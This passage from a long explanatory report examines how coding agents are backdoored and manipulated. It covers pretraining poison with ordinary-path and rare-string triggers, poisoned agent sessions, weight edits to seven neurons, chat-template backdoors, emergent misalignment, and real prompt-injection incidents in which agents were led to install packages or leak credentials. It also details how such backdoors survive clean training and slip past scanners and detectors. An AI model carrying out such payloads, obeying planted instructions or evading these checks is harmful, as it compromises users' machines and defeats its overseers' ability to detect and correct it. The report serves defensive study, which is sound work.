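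The later training used only clean data. The model was first fine-tuned on about 150,000 examples, many of them about command-line work. It was then trained with DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. This produced a simple agent that turns English requests into commands.

The payload was one fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and immediately runs it. Many legitimate programs use the same form of command for installation. The attacker can change what the attack does, even long after training has ended, by replacing the script.

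**Rare and ordinary triggers.** The rare trigger was a row of ten small East Asian full stops, which normal text doesn't contain. An attacker would have to put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a support ticket. That resembles prompt injection, but the planted text contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find only odd punctuation.

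The ordinary trigger was any file path that contained the word `anthropic`, such as `/opt/anthropic/etc/`. Hu and colleagues made up all the paths. People working on Anthropic's computers might type such a path in a normal request, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything once the agent is in use. Schuster's team had similarly targeted single projects through the text at the top of their files.

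The poison also came in two forms, an older one that demonstrates the behaviour and a newer one that states it. In the older form, each document is a made-up conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The attacker doesn't know which markers the developer will use to separate the speakers, so the researchers used 32 public formats and left out the one their own agent would use.

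The newer form states the rule in prose. One document, a note on a routine software fix, mentioned that a step at a certain Anthropic path now runs the download command. Others were written as forum answers, manuals or change logs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents. To vary the text, the researchers combined 50 styles with 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields, which gives 500,000 combinations.

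### Success at 0.1% poison

Hu's team tested each model on about 1,000 requests per trigger and generated 32 answers to each request. On the main measure, a request counts as a success if the attacker's command appears in at least one of the 32 answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs, with the percentage for a single try in brackets.

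| Trigger and form of poison | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, rule stated | 13.1 (0.7) | 51.9 (10.9) | 92.7 (50.9) |
| Rare string, rule stated | 2.1 (0.1) | 4.0 (0.4) | 10.5 (1.8) |
| File path, demonstrated | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.0) | 3.2 (0.1) |
| Rare string, demonstrated | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

If each try had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 32 tries would succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.9³²). The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a popular product, but the single-try figure better describes the risk to someone making one request. For the largest model with a file path, that risk is still about one in two.

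With the rare string, successes came from a small group of requests. If every request had the average 1.8% chance of succeeding on each try, about 44% would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. An attacker who learned which requests work could target those.

Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the largest model's backdoor. With the file path, success in 32 tries was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had been only 30.2% after pretraining, probably because the model hadn't yet learned to answer requests in a conversation. The developer's training therefore made the backdoor usable. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor from Zhan's agents, but those agents had already learned the conversation format and had learned the attack in a different way.

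A normal quality check would have missed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests.

Hu and colleagues think stated rules work better than demonstrations because the model learns a fact it can use in any format, while clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of replies, but they didn't test this explanation. Demonstrations can also work, since Zhang's team used fake conversations for its gibberish attack and the attack survived. A simple payload may depend less on the format of the poisoned data.

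The table compares triggers that were tested on different kinds of requests. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, and one published example asks for a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is a natural answer to that request, so the backdoor mainly has to supply the attacker's address. The rare-string test excluded download and installation requests. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The controls also didn't include setup requests with another company's path, so they can't show how often the backdoor would activate for other companies' paths.

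### Does it get worse with size?

Model size hardly mattered in Souly's experiments, but in Hu's, success on file paths rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7% as models got larger. The payloads probably explain the difference. Even a tiny model can produce gibberish, but to run the attacker's command, an agent has to apply a rule it read in a manual or a forum post to a request in a conversation.

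Success varied widely between runs, though, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model and from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest. All three runs of the largest model did better than any run of the others, so the increase in success at 4 billion weights looks real. The increase from the smallest model to the middle one is less certain, with only three runs of each.

Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. The trend in their results is only weak evidence for this, because it covers just three small model sizes. Commercial models also get much more post-training than 200 command-line tasks, which might teach them to avoid commands that run scripts from unknown sources. The study left out midtraining, so its effect on such a backdoor is unknown.

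### From 500,000 documents to 2,500

Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus takes 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. The lowest dose that Hu's team tried on this corpus with the rare string was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. One person could publish that much with automated tools.

The team ran this test on the largest model with stated rules and trained only one model at each dose. The 10.5% average for the 0.1% dose comes from three runs, and the one used in this test happened to be the most successful, at 20.0%. The smaller doses should therefore be compared with 20.0% rather than the average.

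| Poison in the corpus | Documents | Success in 32 tries | Success in one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 1.4% means that 14 of 1,000 requests produced the command at least once. The same requests without the trigger never did, so the paper is right that the backdoor survives at 0.0005%. But twenty times as much poison gave only 8 successful requests, which is a strong sign that chance plays a large part at these levels, and the 1.4% could easily change with another run.

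The results don't show that a fixed number of documents is enough for this payload. In five runs with 250 documents, across both triggers, the finished agents never produced the command, but those documents were much shorter than Souly's. The attack with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison because it used 500,000 tokens, close to Souly's 420,000. It succeeded 1.4% of the time, while Souly's attack worked reliably. Post-training may explain part of the difference, since Souly's gibberish models did not go through it.

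Other runs used the rare string in 50,000 poisoned documents, with a corpus sized to each model. The attack succeeded 0.6% of the time on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest. The largest model's corpus was two and a half times as big as the middle one's, so perhaps clean text does dilute this kind of attack. The difference could also be due to chance, since each figure comes from one model.

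### Getting past the filters

Hu's team added its poison after FineWeb's filters had run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it would have got into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a planted web comment has a 0.13% chance of getting in. At that rate, it would take about 1.9 million attempts to get 2,500 comments in.

The researchers argue that filters have little to detect when the poison consists of stated rules, because the documents read like ordinary technical writing. Removing near-copies would probably miss most of them too, since their topics and styles vary so much. But they all contain the attacker's web address, so a developer could look for an unfamiliar address that appears beside a download command in half a million unrelated documents. The address would stand out less in only 2,500 documents. An attacker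 could also register several addresses, although each might then need its own poisoned documents.

Because the command is fixed, the defender also has another chance to stop the attack once the agent is in use. A sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses would block the download, whatever the trigger was. Hu and colleagues recommend checks of this kind because nobody can guarantee a clean corpus.

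Neither defence would do much against a coding agent that adds a small flaw suited to each project, because there is no fixed text to search for and no download to block. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can learn to write varied vulnerabilities when triggered, but it did so by training the model directly. Hu's team started from planted text, and their model learned only to reproduce a memorised command. Neither study tested whether planted pages could teach a model to fit its flaws to the code it is working on.

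## Poisoned fine-tuning data and altered model weights

An attacker who plants web pages cannot control how a developer filters the corpus or trains the model afterwards. Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 planted documents before their largest agent often ran the attacker's command. An attacker who tampers at a later stage may need only a few hundred examples, and one who can change the finished model's weights may need hardly any, though in both cases the main difficulty is getting access.

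### Who can tamper after pretraining

Most developers build an agent by downloading an open model and fine-tuning it on datasets that other people have shared or on recorded agent sessions. Some then publish the fine-tuned model, and others build on it.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes three things an attacker can tamper with: the fine-tuning data, the base model, and the environment in which a developer records agent sessions. Tampering with the environment poisons the training data indirectly. For example, if a company records a web-browsing agent obeying instructions planted on a page, then trains its next model on that recording, the prompt injection becomes poisoned training data.

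| Where the attacker tampers | Access needed | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages for pretraining | Any site that a crawler visits | A tiny share of the text |
| Shared fine-tuning dataset | An account on the site that hosts it, or a job writing examples | Some of the examples |
| Recorded agent sessions | A page or tool the agent will use | What the agent reads and perhaps what it does |
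| Downloadable model | An account on a model-sharing site and some computing power | The data, the training and the weights |
| A company's own model | Permission to change the stored weights | The weights |

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so a few bad examples have more effect. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes an attack that needs as few as 90 bad examples, which an attacker could slip into a crowdsourced dataset or one bought from a contractor. When companies train on users' conversations and ratings, anyone with an account has a similar way to poison the data.

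Publishing a backdoored model is also cheap. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, one researcher describes putting backdoors in open code models, each of which took a single graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours to train. Such a processor rents for a few dollars an hour, so the training probably cost well under $100 per model. AISLE's list of models includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a common choice for people who run a code model on their own computer. The researcher complains that teams usually trust a downloaded model once its output looks right on a few samples, but that check doesn't test for a backdoor.

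Besides the weights, a model download usually includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the instructions and messages into the text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) altered the template of a 14-billion-weight model used with the coding agent OpenHands. When the developer typed "make it production ready", the template quietly added an instruction to load a script from the attacker's address in any app the model built. The attack stole a login token for the developer's editor. In five runs without the phrase, the generated files contained nothing unusual. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the attack, because it did not change them.

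### Coding agents trained on poisoned sessions

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report published on 12 November, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A paper from the same month, with three of the same authors, describes one such attack in detail.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) started with about 2,400 recordings in which a large model solved coding tasks correctly using Claude Code. They copied some and inserted a made-up keyword into a tool's output in each copy. In the next turn, the agent noted the keyword in its reasoning and called a tool with the attacker's command. One command deleted the project's files, another sent the attacker everything the user later typed in the terminal, and a third let the attacker connect to the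 computer. With the last two, the agent then finished its normal task, so the user might notice nothing.

The team fine-tuned two open models on this material, with 4 and 9 billion weights. They counted an attack as successful if the command ran and had its intended effect. On new tasks of the kind used in training, 86% to 100% of attempts succeeded at the two highest poisoning rates. Five popular GitHub projects that the models had not trained on were a harder test:

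| Poisoned sessions per 100 clean ones | Success on the five projects |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0% |
| 25 | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50 | 84.1–94.8% |

The zero result comes from tests of one command, while the other rows cover all three. At the middle poisoning rate, the training set held about 600 poisoned sessions. Few outsiders could contribute that much to a shared dataset of this size, so the attack suits someone who publishes the whole model. But the number and share of poisoned sessions rose together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. In a larger dataset, 600 sessions might be enough even though they would be a much smaller share.

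The attack also depended on the model's reasoning. When the researchers removed the lines in which the agent acknowledged the keyword and the command, the attack's success rate on the five projects fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. A user who can read the reasoning would therefore have a good chance of spotting this backdoor. Later backdoors may be harder to spot, since Syros and colleagues cite work that trained a model to carry out an attack while its reasoning looked harmless.

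Fine-tuning on the poisoned sessions made both models worse at ordinary programming. The attackers then used a short round of reinforcement learning to repair the damage. On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller model fell from 42.9% to 38.1%, then recovered to 40.9%. On a set of command-line tasks, it ended at 35.6%, above its original 31.0%. The paper concludes that this training recovers "most or all" of the loss, but this overstates the recovery of the larger model, which fell from 54.3% to 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified and stayed at 47.3%. The claim fits the results better if runs that hit the time limit are excluded, but a user would notice those too. The original models did not get the reinforcement learning, so the smaller model's gain doesn't show that a poisoned model can beat a clean one trained the same way.

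The reinforcement learning barely changed the backdoor's success rate, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one.

The models learned the backdoor from Claude Code sessions, but it also worked in other harnesses. In Pi, an open-source harness, the attack succeeded 74% to 77% of the time. In OpenAI's Codex, where commands have a different format, it succeeded 37% of the time with the smaller model and 63% with the larger. An attacker can also deliberately restrict the backdoor to certain harnesses. In one version, the command ran only if the harness offered a scheduling tool found in Claude Code. The attack succeeded 62.8% and 95.0% of the time with the tool and never without it, even when the keyword was present. A company that tests a model in a simplified harness could easily miss such a backdoor.

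### Editing seven neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that puts a backdoor into a model by rewriting a few of its neurons instead of training it on poisoned data in the usual way. Neurons are small units that each make one calculation. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, found the method's central idea on its own in February 2026 while helping with the research.

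Lazarus works on the last layer that contains such neurons, just before the model chooses the next token. Let *s* be the list of numbers with which the model represents the text so far. Each neuron has three lists of weights, *g*, *u* and *d*, and adds

silu(*g* · *s*) × (*u* · *s*) × *d*

to the layer's output, where silu(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^−*z*). The first factor is a gate. If *g* · *s* is −10, the gate is about −0.0005 and the neuron does almost nothing. If it is +10, the gate is about 10 and the neuron pushes the output hard in the direction *d*.

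Many neurons contribute so little on normal text that the attacker can overwrite them with little effect. The new *g* opens the gate only at the right point after the trigger, and the new *d* points towards one token of the attacker's command. The first edited neuron produces the first token, the second responds to the trigger followed by that token and produces the next, and so on. A command therefore needs about one neuron per token. A command to download and run a script takes only a few tokens, and the script can be any length.

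Zeng and colleagues altered NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B by adjusting seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 recorded sessions, seven with the trigger and 16 without. The model then predicted the whole payload in at least 98.8% of new sessions that contained the trigger. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter. When the trigger appeared in the tools' output or the agent's own text, it predicted the whole payload in 51.0% of sessions after being altered using 23 sessions, and in 83.7% after being altered using about 2,400. Neither model predicted the payload in any test session without the trigger.

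The payload in these tests was a harmless command that prints a short message, and the rates come from recorded sessions rather than agents at work. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which an altered Nemotron agent spent three turns repairing a web server as normal. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the agent downloaded and ran an outside script.

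Standard benchmarks would probably not expose the edit. With one attempt per task, the clean Qwen model solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each of two altered versions solved 37. That difference could easily be chance. However, Lazarus is less flexible than a backdoor from fine-tuning because it spells out exact tokens. When the team tried to make one edit work in several harnesses, success ranged from 26% to 75%.

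The attacker needs write access to the weights, which could come from a stolen account or a breach of the storage system. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

### What an inspector needs to know

A buyer of a finished model can't search its training data, but may be able to examine its behaviour or its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) argues that a useful test can't assume anything about the trigger or the payload. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's scanner relies on three signs. When the trigger appears, a backdoored model pays unusual attention to it and its output becomes much less random. The model also tends to reveal poisoned data it has memorised, and it often reacts to rough versions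 of the trigger. Looking for memorised data probably wouldn't help against Lazarus, because the whole model is never trained on poisoned text and so has little to memorise.

Zeng's team therefore looked at the weights. They gave two leading AI agents 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, one at a time. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours. They had no original model for comparison and no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look.

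| Verdict | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited model, called edited | 83 | 64 |
| Edited model, called clean | 0 | 47 |
| Edited model, no decision | 31 | 3 |
| Clean model, called edited | 1 | 2 |
| Clean model, called clean | 0 | 96 |
| Clean model, no decision | 102 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits but never declared any model clean, so it can flag edited models but can't confirm that a model is unedited. Opus 5.5 did declare some models clean, and was wrong about roughly a third of them. Edited models would be much rarer in a real collection, so most models it declared clean would be unedited, but an edited model would still have a 41% chance of being declared clean.

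The researchers also built an automatic detector from the agents' methods and their own knowledge of the attack. It looks for neurons in the last layer whose weights are unusually large or small, or point in suspicious directions. They trained it on 151 of the models and tested it on others that they had set aside. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models in the test set (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

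At that false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false if edited models were rare. If one model in 1,000 on a sharing site had such an edit, then among 10,000 models the detector would catch about nine of the ten edited ones and wrongly flag about 970 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. At Astra's rates, about one in 14 would be real, and there would be few enough alarms to investigate by hand. Both false-alarm rates are uncertain. The detector's was measured on only 31 clean test models and could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

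The test conditions also strongly favored the detector. All the edited models were variants of three base models, altered with the same method, and some of the features the detector checks come directly from how Lazarus builds its neurons. An attacker who knew this could spread the edit over more neurons or use another layer. The test did not include backdoors from fine-tuning, such as Kerkoporta's, which change many weights slightly.

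Comparing a model with its original is more reliable. According to Pogorelec, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, said on Microsoft's research blog that reliable detection needs the unmodified weights. Lazarus stands out in this comparison because it changes a few neurons by a lot, while legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly. But a backdoor added by fine-tuning would look much like any other fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't help if someone tampered with the original. Zeng and colleagues also recommend digital signatures, which can show that nobody has changed a model since the signer approved it, but not that the model was safe at that point.

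### How insecure code changes unrelated answers

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which gave the effect its name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests and answers, adapted from the data behind *Sleeper Agents*. The requests didn't ask for anything unsafe, but every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

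The researchers then asked the model eight open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The researchers had picked these eight questions partly because they brought out the effect. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions chosen in advance.

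Two controls help to explain the result. A model trained on the same number of secure answers gave no harmful replies to the eight questions. Another model, trained on the same insecure code but with requests that included a good reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security, almost never gave harmful replies. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause them. The original model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would insert flaws into a stranger's program without mentioning them.

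OpenAI researchers found support for this in June 2025, when they identified a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the misalignment. Other teams produced the same effect by training models on bad medical or financial advice, so it isn't limited to code.

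The toxic persona may not explain every case. *Backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning* describes reasoning models trained to misbehave after a trigger. When the trigger appeared, some models wrote in their reasoning that it meant the user wanted them to do something bad, and they presented themselves as helpful and honest rather than toxic.

This side effect could give an attacker away, because someone would notice a coding assistant that talks about enslaving people. A trigger can hide the side effect. Betley's team trained another version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. This version gave harmful answers to about half of the unrelated questions when the trigger was present, and to less than 0.1% when it was absent.

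A scanner could have flagged much of the insecure code in these experiments, but harmful fine-tuning data can look harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They let it practise against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. This gave the attacker a big advantage, because an outsider usually can't test material repeatedly against a company's private filter. Even so, a dataset that has passed a screen can be unsafe, particularly if the screen is public.

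### When clean data sharpens a backdoor

Adding plenty of clean data might weaken any poison that developers have missed. Doubling the clean data slightly weakened the plain attack by Aghakhani's team.

But clean data that closely resembles the poison can also make a backdoor more precise. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 100 programs with a trigger and an unsafe setting, and no similar programs without the trigger. A model can predict all 100 correctly by always using the unsafe setting, without learning to rely on the trigger. It would then use that setting in any similar program, and an ordinary test would probably expose the unsafe behavior.

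Adding 900 similar programs with the safe setting and no trigger to 100 poisoned programs cuts the poisoning rate from 100% to 10%, but it also makes the trigger useful for predicting which setting comes next. The trained model may look safe in tests and still choose the unsafe setting when the trigger appears.

Attackers can add contrasting examples to the training data themselves, as Schuster's team did to confine its payload to one project. Kerkoporta paired every poisoned session with a copy that lacked the keyword and the command, because the researchers suspected the model might otherwise run the command after any similar tool output. In the main tests, the models almost never ran it without the keyword.

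Unrelated text would not train the model to rely on the trigger in the same way, and may still weaken the attack. But a developer who fine-tunes a coding agent will naturally add good examples of the same kind of work, and those may supply the contrast missing from the attacker's data. The resulting backdoor could be harder to notice than the original poison.

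## Planted instructions in the files that agents read

An attacker can also make a coding agent run a command by planting an instruction in a file, web page or bug report that the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. At least one such attack has led to unwanted software on users' computers.

Security writers often use "poisoning" for planted instructions as well as for planted training data, because in both cases somebody plants bad material and waits for an AI system to take it in. But an injected instruction takes effect at once without changing the model's weights, and it stops affecting new sessions when someone removes the text. A company that mistakes an injection for a backdoor might withdraw a sound model and leave the planted file in place. If it mistakes a backdoor for an injection, it would still have a backdoored model after cleaning its files.

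Reading the suspicious text helps to distinguish an injected instruction from a backdoor, because the instruction has to describe the action somewhere, while a backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary product name. Giving the same files to an unrelated model also helps. Many models will follow the same injected instruction, but a backdoor works only in the model that has it and in models built from that one.

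### Why models confuse data with instructions

Programmers prevent SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for untrusted text. The harness joins the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any files into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where a file begins and ends, but they are tokens too, and their only effect is what the model learned in training. Any token in the sequence, including one from a stranger's web page, can influence what the model does next.

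Developers train models to give less weight to commands in files and search results. This makes injection less likely to work, but a model may still follow a planted command. It is also hard to define what the model should learn, because agents need to follow some instructions in files, such as a setup guide that lists a package to install before running the tests. Whether an agent should follow such an instruction depends on who wrote it and whether the user would agree, and the text may not show either.

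TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports a test in which all three agents treated website documentation as instructions. The documentation pointed to unclaimed package names, which an attacker could register, as they could the package names that models invent.

### Demonstrations

Injection can work even when the user is trying to be careful. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which a user asks an agent to assess the code of an open-source library. Text spread across the library's files then leads the agent to run the attacker's program.

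AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responds to similar research on two of Amazon's coding tools. The attacks required an open chat session and an agent that read a malicious file. But the agent could read files with search commands that ran without the user's approval, and invisible characters could sometimes disguise the planted text.

These demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often such attacks happen or succeed in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the files and the task.

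### Four incidents

In July 2025 a hacker got a destructive prompt into Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for Visual Studio Code. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt instructed the agent to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an access token in the project's build system had overly broad permissions, and that the hacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository. An automatic release then sent the code to users in version 1.84.0.

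The agent never received the prompt because the planted code had a syntax error, and AWS reports no changes to customers' systems. According to SC Media, the hacker claimed to have broken the code on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security.

The Amazon Q attack was an unusual case of prompt injection. Google Cloud distinguishes project files that execute from files that instruct an agent, and this attack combined the two. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the planted code was meant to run when the extension started and call Amazon's command-line agent. The prompt was therefore part of the tool, not something the agent found while working. Anyone able to plant that code could have shipped ordinary malware instead, so the incident is better evidence about Amazon's release process than about how easily a model follows planted instructions.

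The next attack did exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions. In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone could file a report and that Claude could run commands while analysing it. The security researcher Adnan Khan privately warned Cline about this on 1 January 2026, but the company did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February.

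By then someone had already exploited the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to a bug report of 28 January whose title contained an instruction to install the attacker's "helper" package before continuing with the analysis. The bug-sorting job had few permissions, but it shared a store of saved files, called a cache, with the job that published new versions of Cline. The attacker could plant files in the cache to run code in the publishing job and steal its credentials. Engineers call this step cache poisoning, but it doesn't involve training a model either.

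Cline removed the bug-sorting job within half an hour of Khan's post, but its staff deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that users hadn't asked for. The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though some may have come from automated build systems. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably demonstrating the flaw, since OpenClaw is not malware. The attacker could have used the same token to distribute a program that steals passwords.

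In October 2026 Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an `AGENTS.md` file planted in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Codex and some other agents load a rules file of that name from the folder in which they start. The planted file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained an instruction to install `function-color`, a package already known to be malicious. The agent tried to install it, and Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reports that it blocked the installation before any code ran.

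Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever's headline suggests that it came from the web, and the company showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click. David (2026) adds in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default, though they display a notification. It's also unclear what harm the package would have done, because the malware campaign behind it targets Windows, while the planted file used a macOS program to start the installation.

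Forever then tested the customer's file and reported that Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. Forever also reported that Claude Code leaked a login token about half the time in a separate test, which used a file Forever had written. The customer's file also contained an instruction to change Codex's settings for the whole computer, so deleting the file would not have undone the attack if the agent had complied.

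The most recent incident involved far more websites. Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* (2026) summarises a finding published on 5 December 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found 531 web domains serving the same file at an address where agents often look for a plain-text version of a page. The file described a backup service called GitCopies and told agents to send the service a project's entire saved history at the start and end of each session and several times in between. That history can include passwords that a programmer committed by mistake and later deleted.

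The file's instructions were not hidden, and they came with sensible advice, such as never committing secrets, and a notice that the server's login did not protect the stored copies. Of the 523 hosts with a recorded address, 521 were in two neighbouring network ranges, which suggests a single operator or shared software. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent followed the instructions. The operator's intent is also unproven, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for hundreds of sites, most of them parked, newly registered or used for gambling, to recommend a month-old backup service to coding agents.

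### Planted examples in a searchable collection

Some planted material contains no instructions. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) planted examples of vulnerable code in a collection that a coding tool searches for matches to add to its prompt. They call the attack knowledge poisoning, although it involves no training.

They started with 12,053 pieces of code in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability. To make the poisoned examples, they put a chosen flaw into each of 85 safe Java or C functions. One function checked that a file name pointed inside the log folder before letting a user download the file. The poisoned version replaced that check with a command that only removes spaces from the ends of the name. Each planted function had a comment falsely claiming that it was safe, such as "All file paths are validated and normalized".

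The planted functions made up 0.7% of the enlarged collection, one for each of 85 programming requests. For every request, the search placed the matching planted function among its top three results. The table shows how many of the 85 generated programs had the intended flaw, with and without CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt.

| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
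|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 68 | 34 |
| Code Llama, 13 billion | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 68 | 51 |

When the researchers gave Code Llama safe versions of the functions instead, 25 of its 85 programs still had the flaw, so the poison accounts for about 54 of the 79 flawed programs. Gadey and colleagues report no baseline for the other two models.

The false comments made little difference to the attack on Code Llama, which still succeeded 77 times without them. The model therefore seems mainly to have copied the code, much as the agents tested by Sun and colleagues copied flaws from neighbouring files. Rewording the requests also had little effect, with 78 successes. In 50 other security-related tasks that the attack wasn't designed for, the search returned a poisoned function eight times, and six of the resulting programs were vulnerable.

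One planted function per request was enough because the search looks for the closest match, however rare it is in the collection. In training, by contrast, the other examples that affect the same behaviour can outweigh a single one. A larger collection might still weaken the attack if it contained more safe functions that matched the request equally well.

The exact success rates are uncertain because another AI model judged whether each program was vulnerable. It found the flaw in 68 of Qwen's 85 programs, but a second judge found it in all 85. The three models that wrote the programs were also small, and the researchers had switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning. A leading coding agent that reviewed its own work might catch more flaws, but the study didn't test one.

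CodePoisonRAG falls between prompt injection and data poisoning. As with prompt injection, the model's weights stay the same, and deleting the planted entry ends its influence on new requests. But a filter for suspicious commands would find none, because the poison is an ordinary function for the model to imitate. A vulnerability scanner would be more likely to catch it. The attacker publishes the functions in a public dataset and can't control how others use them. If one company searches that dataset and another fine-tunes a model on it, the same file could be a planted example at the first and training poison at the second.

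### Training poison and planted instructions compared

| | Poisoned training data | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Anyone who can get enough material into a corpus or fine-tuning set | Anyone who can write something the agent will read |
| Delay | Until a company trains and releases the next model, often months | None once an agent reads the text |
| Reach | Potentially every user of the model, wherever the trigger appears | Only sessions that read the text |
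| Persistence | Can survive later training and remains in every copy of the model | Ends when someone removes the text, though stolen credentials and changed settings remain |
| Chance of detection | Low before release, since the model can behave normally without the trigger | Higher, since a person can find the text and the agent's log may show what it did |
| Remedy | Repair, retrain or replace the model | Remove the text, revoke credentials, undo changes and limit the agent's permissions |

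Planted instructions are more likely to be detected if someone looks for them. The bug report that led to the Cline theft was public, but Cline's staff didn't act on it. The report's author closed it within minutes and retitled it "user error".

### Whether attackers still need training poison

If one sentence in a bug report can lead to the theft of a company's publishing credentials, poisoning a training corpus may seem like a waste of effort. Injection takes few resources, and an attacker can test the text on a copy of the target's tool and rewrite it until it works. Someone who poisons a corpus may wait months without knowing whether it includes their files.

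Criminals seem to be choosing injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they are developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This evidence is lopsided, however, because planted text on a website is much easier to find than a backdoor in a model.

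The main counterargument is that a backdoor can reach every user of a model and may need nothing planted at the time of use. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, an ordinary file path was enough to trigger the attacker's command. A company could check every document its agent reads and find nothing suspicious, because its own staff had typed the trigger.

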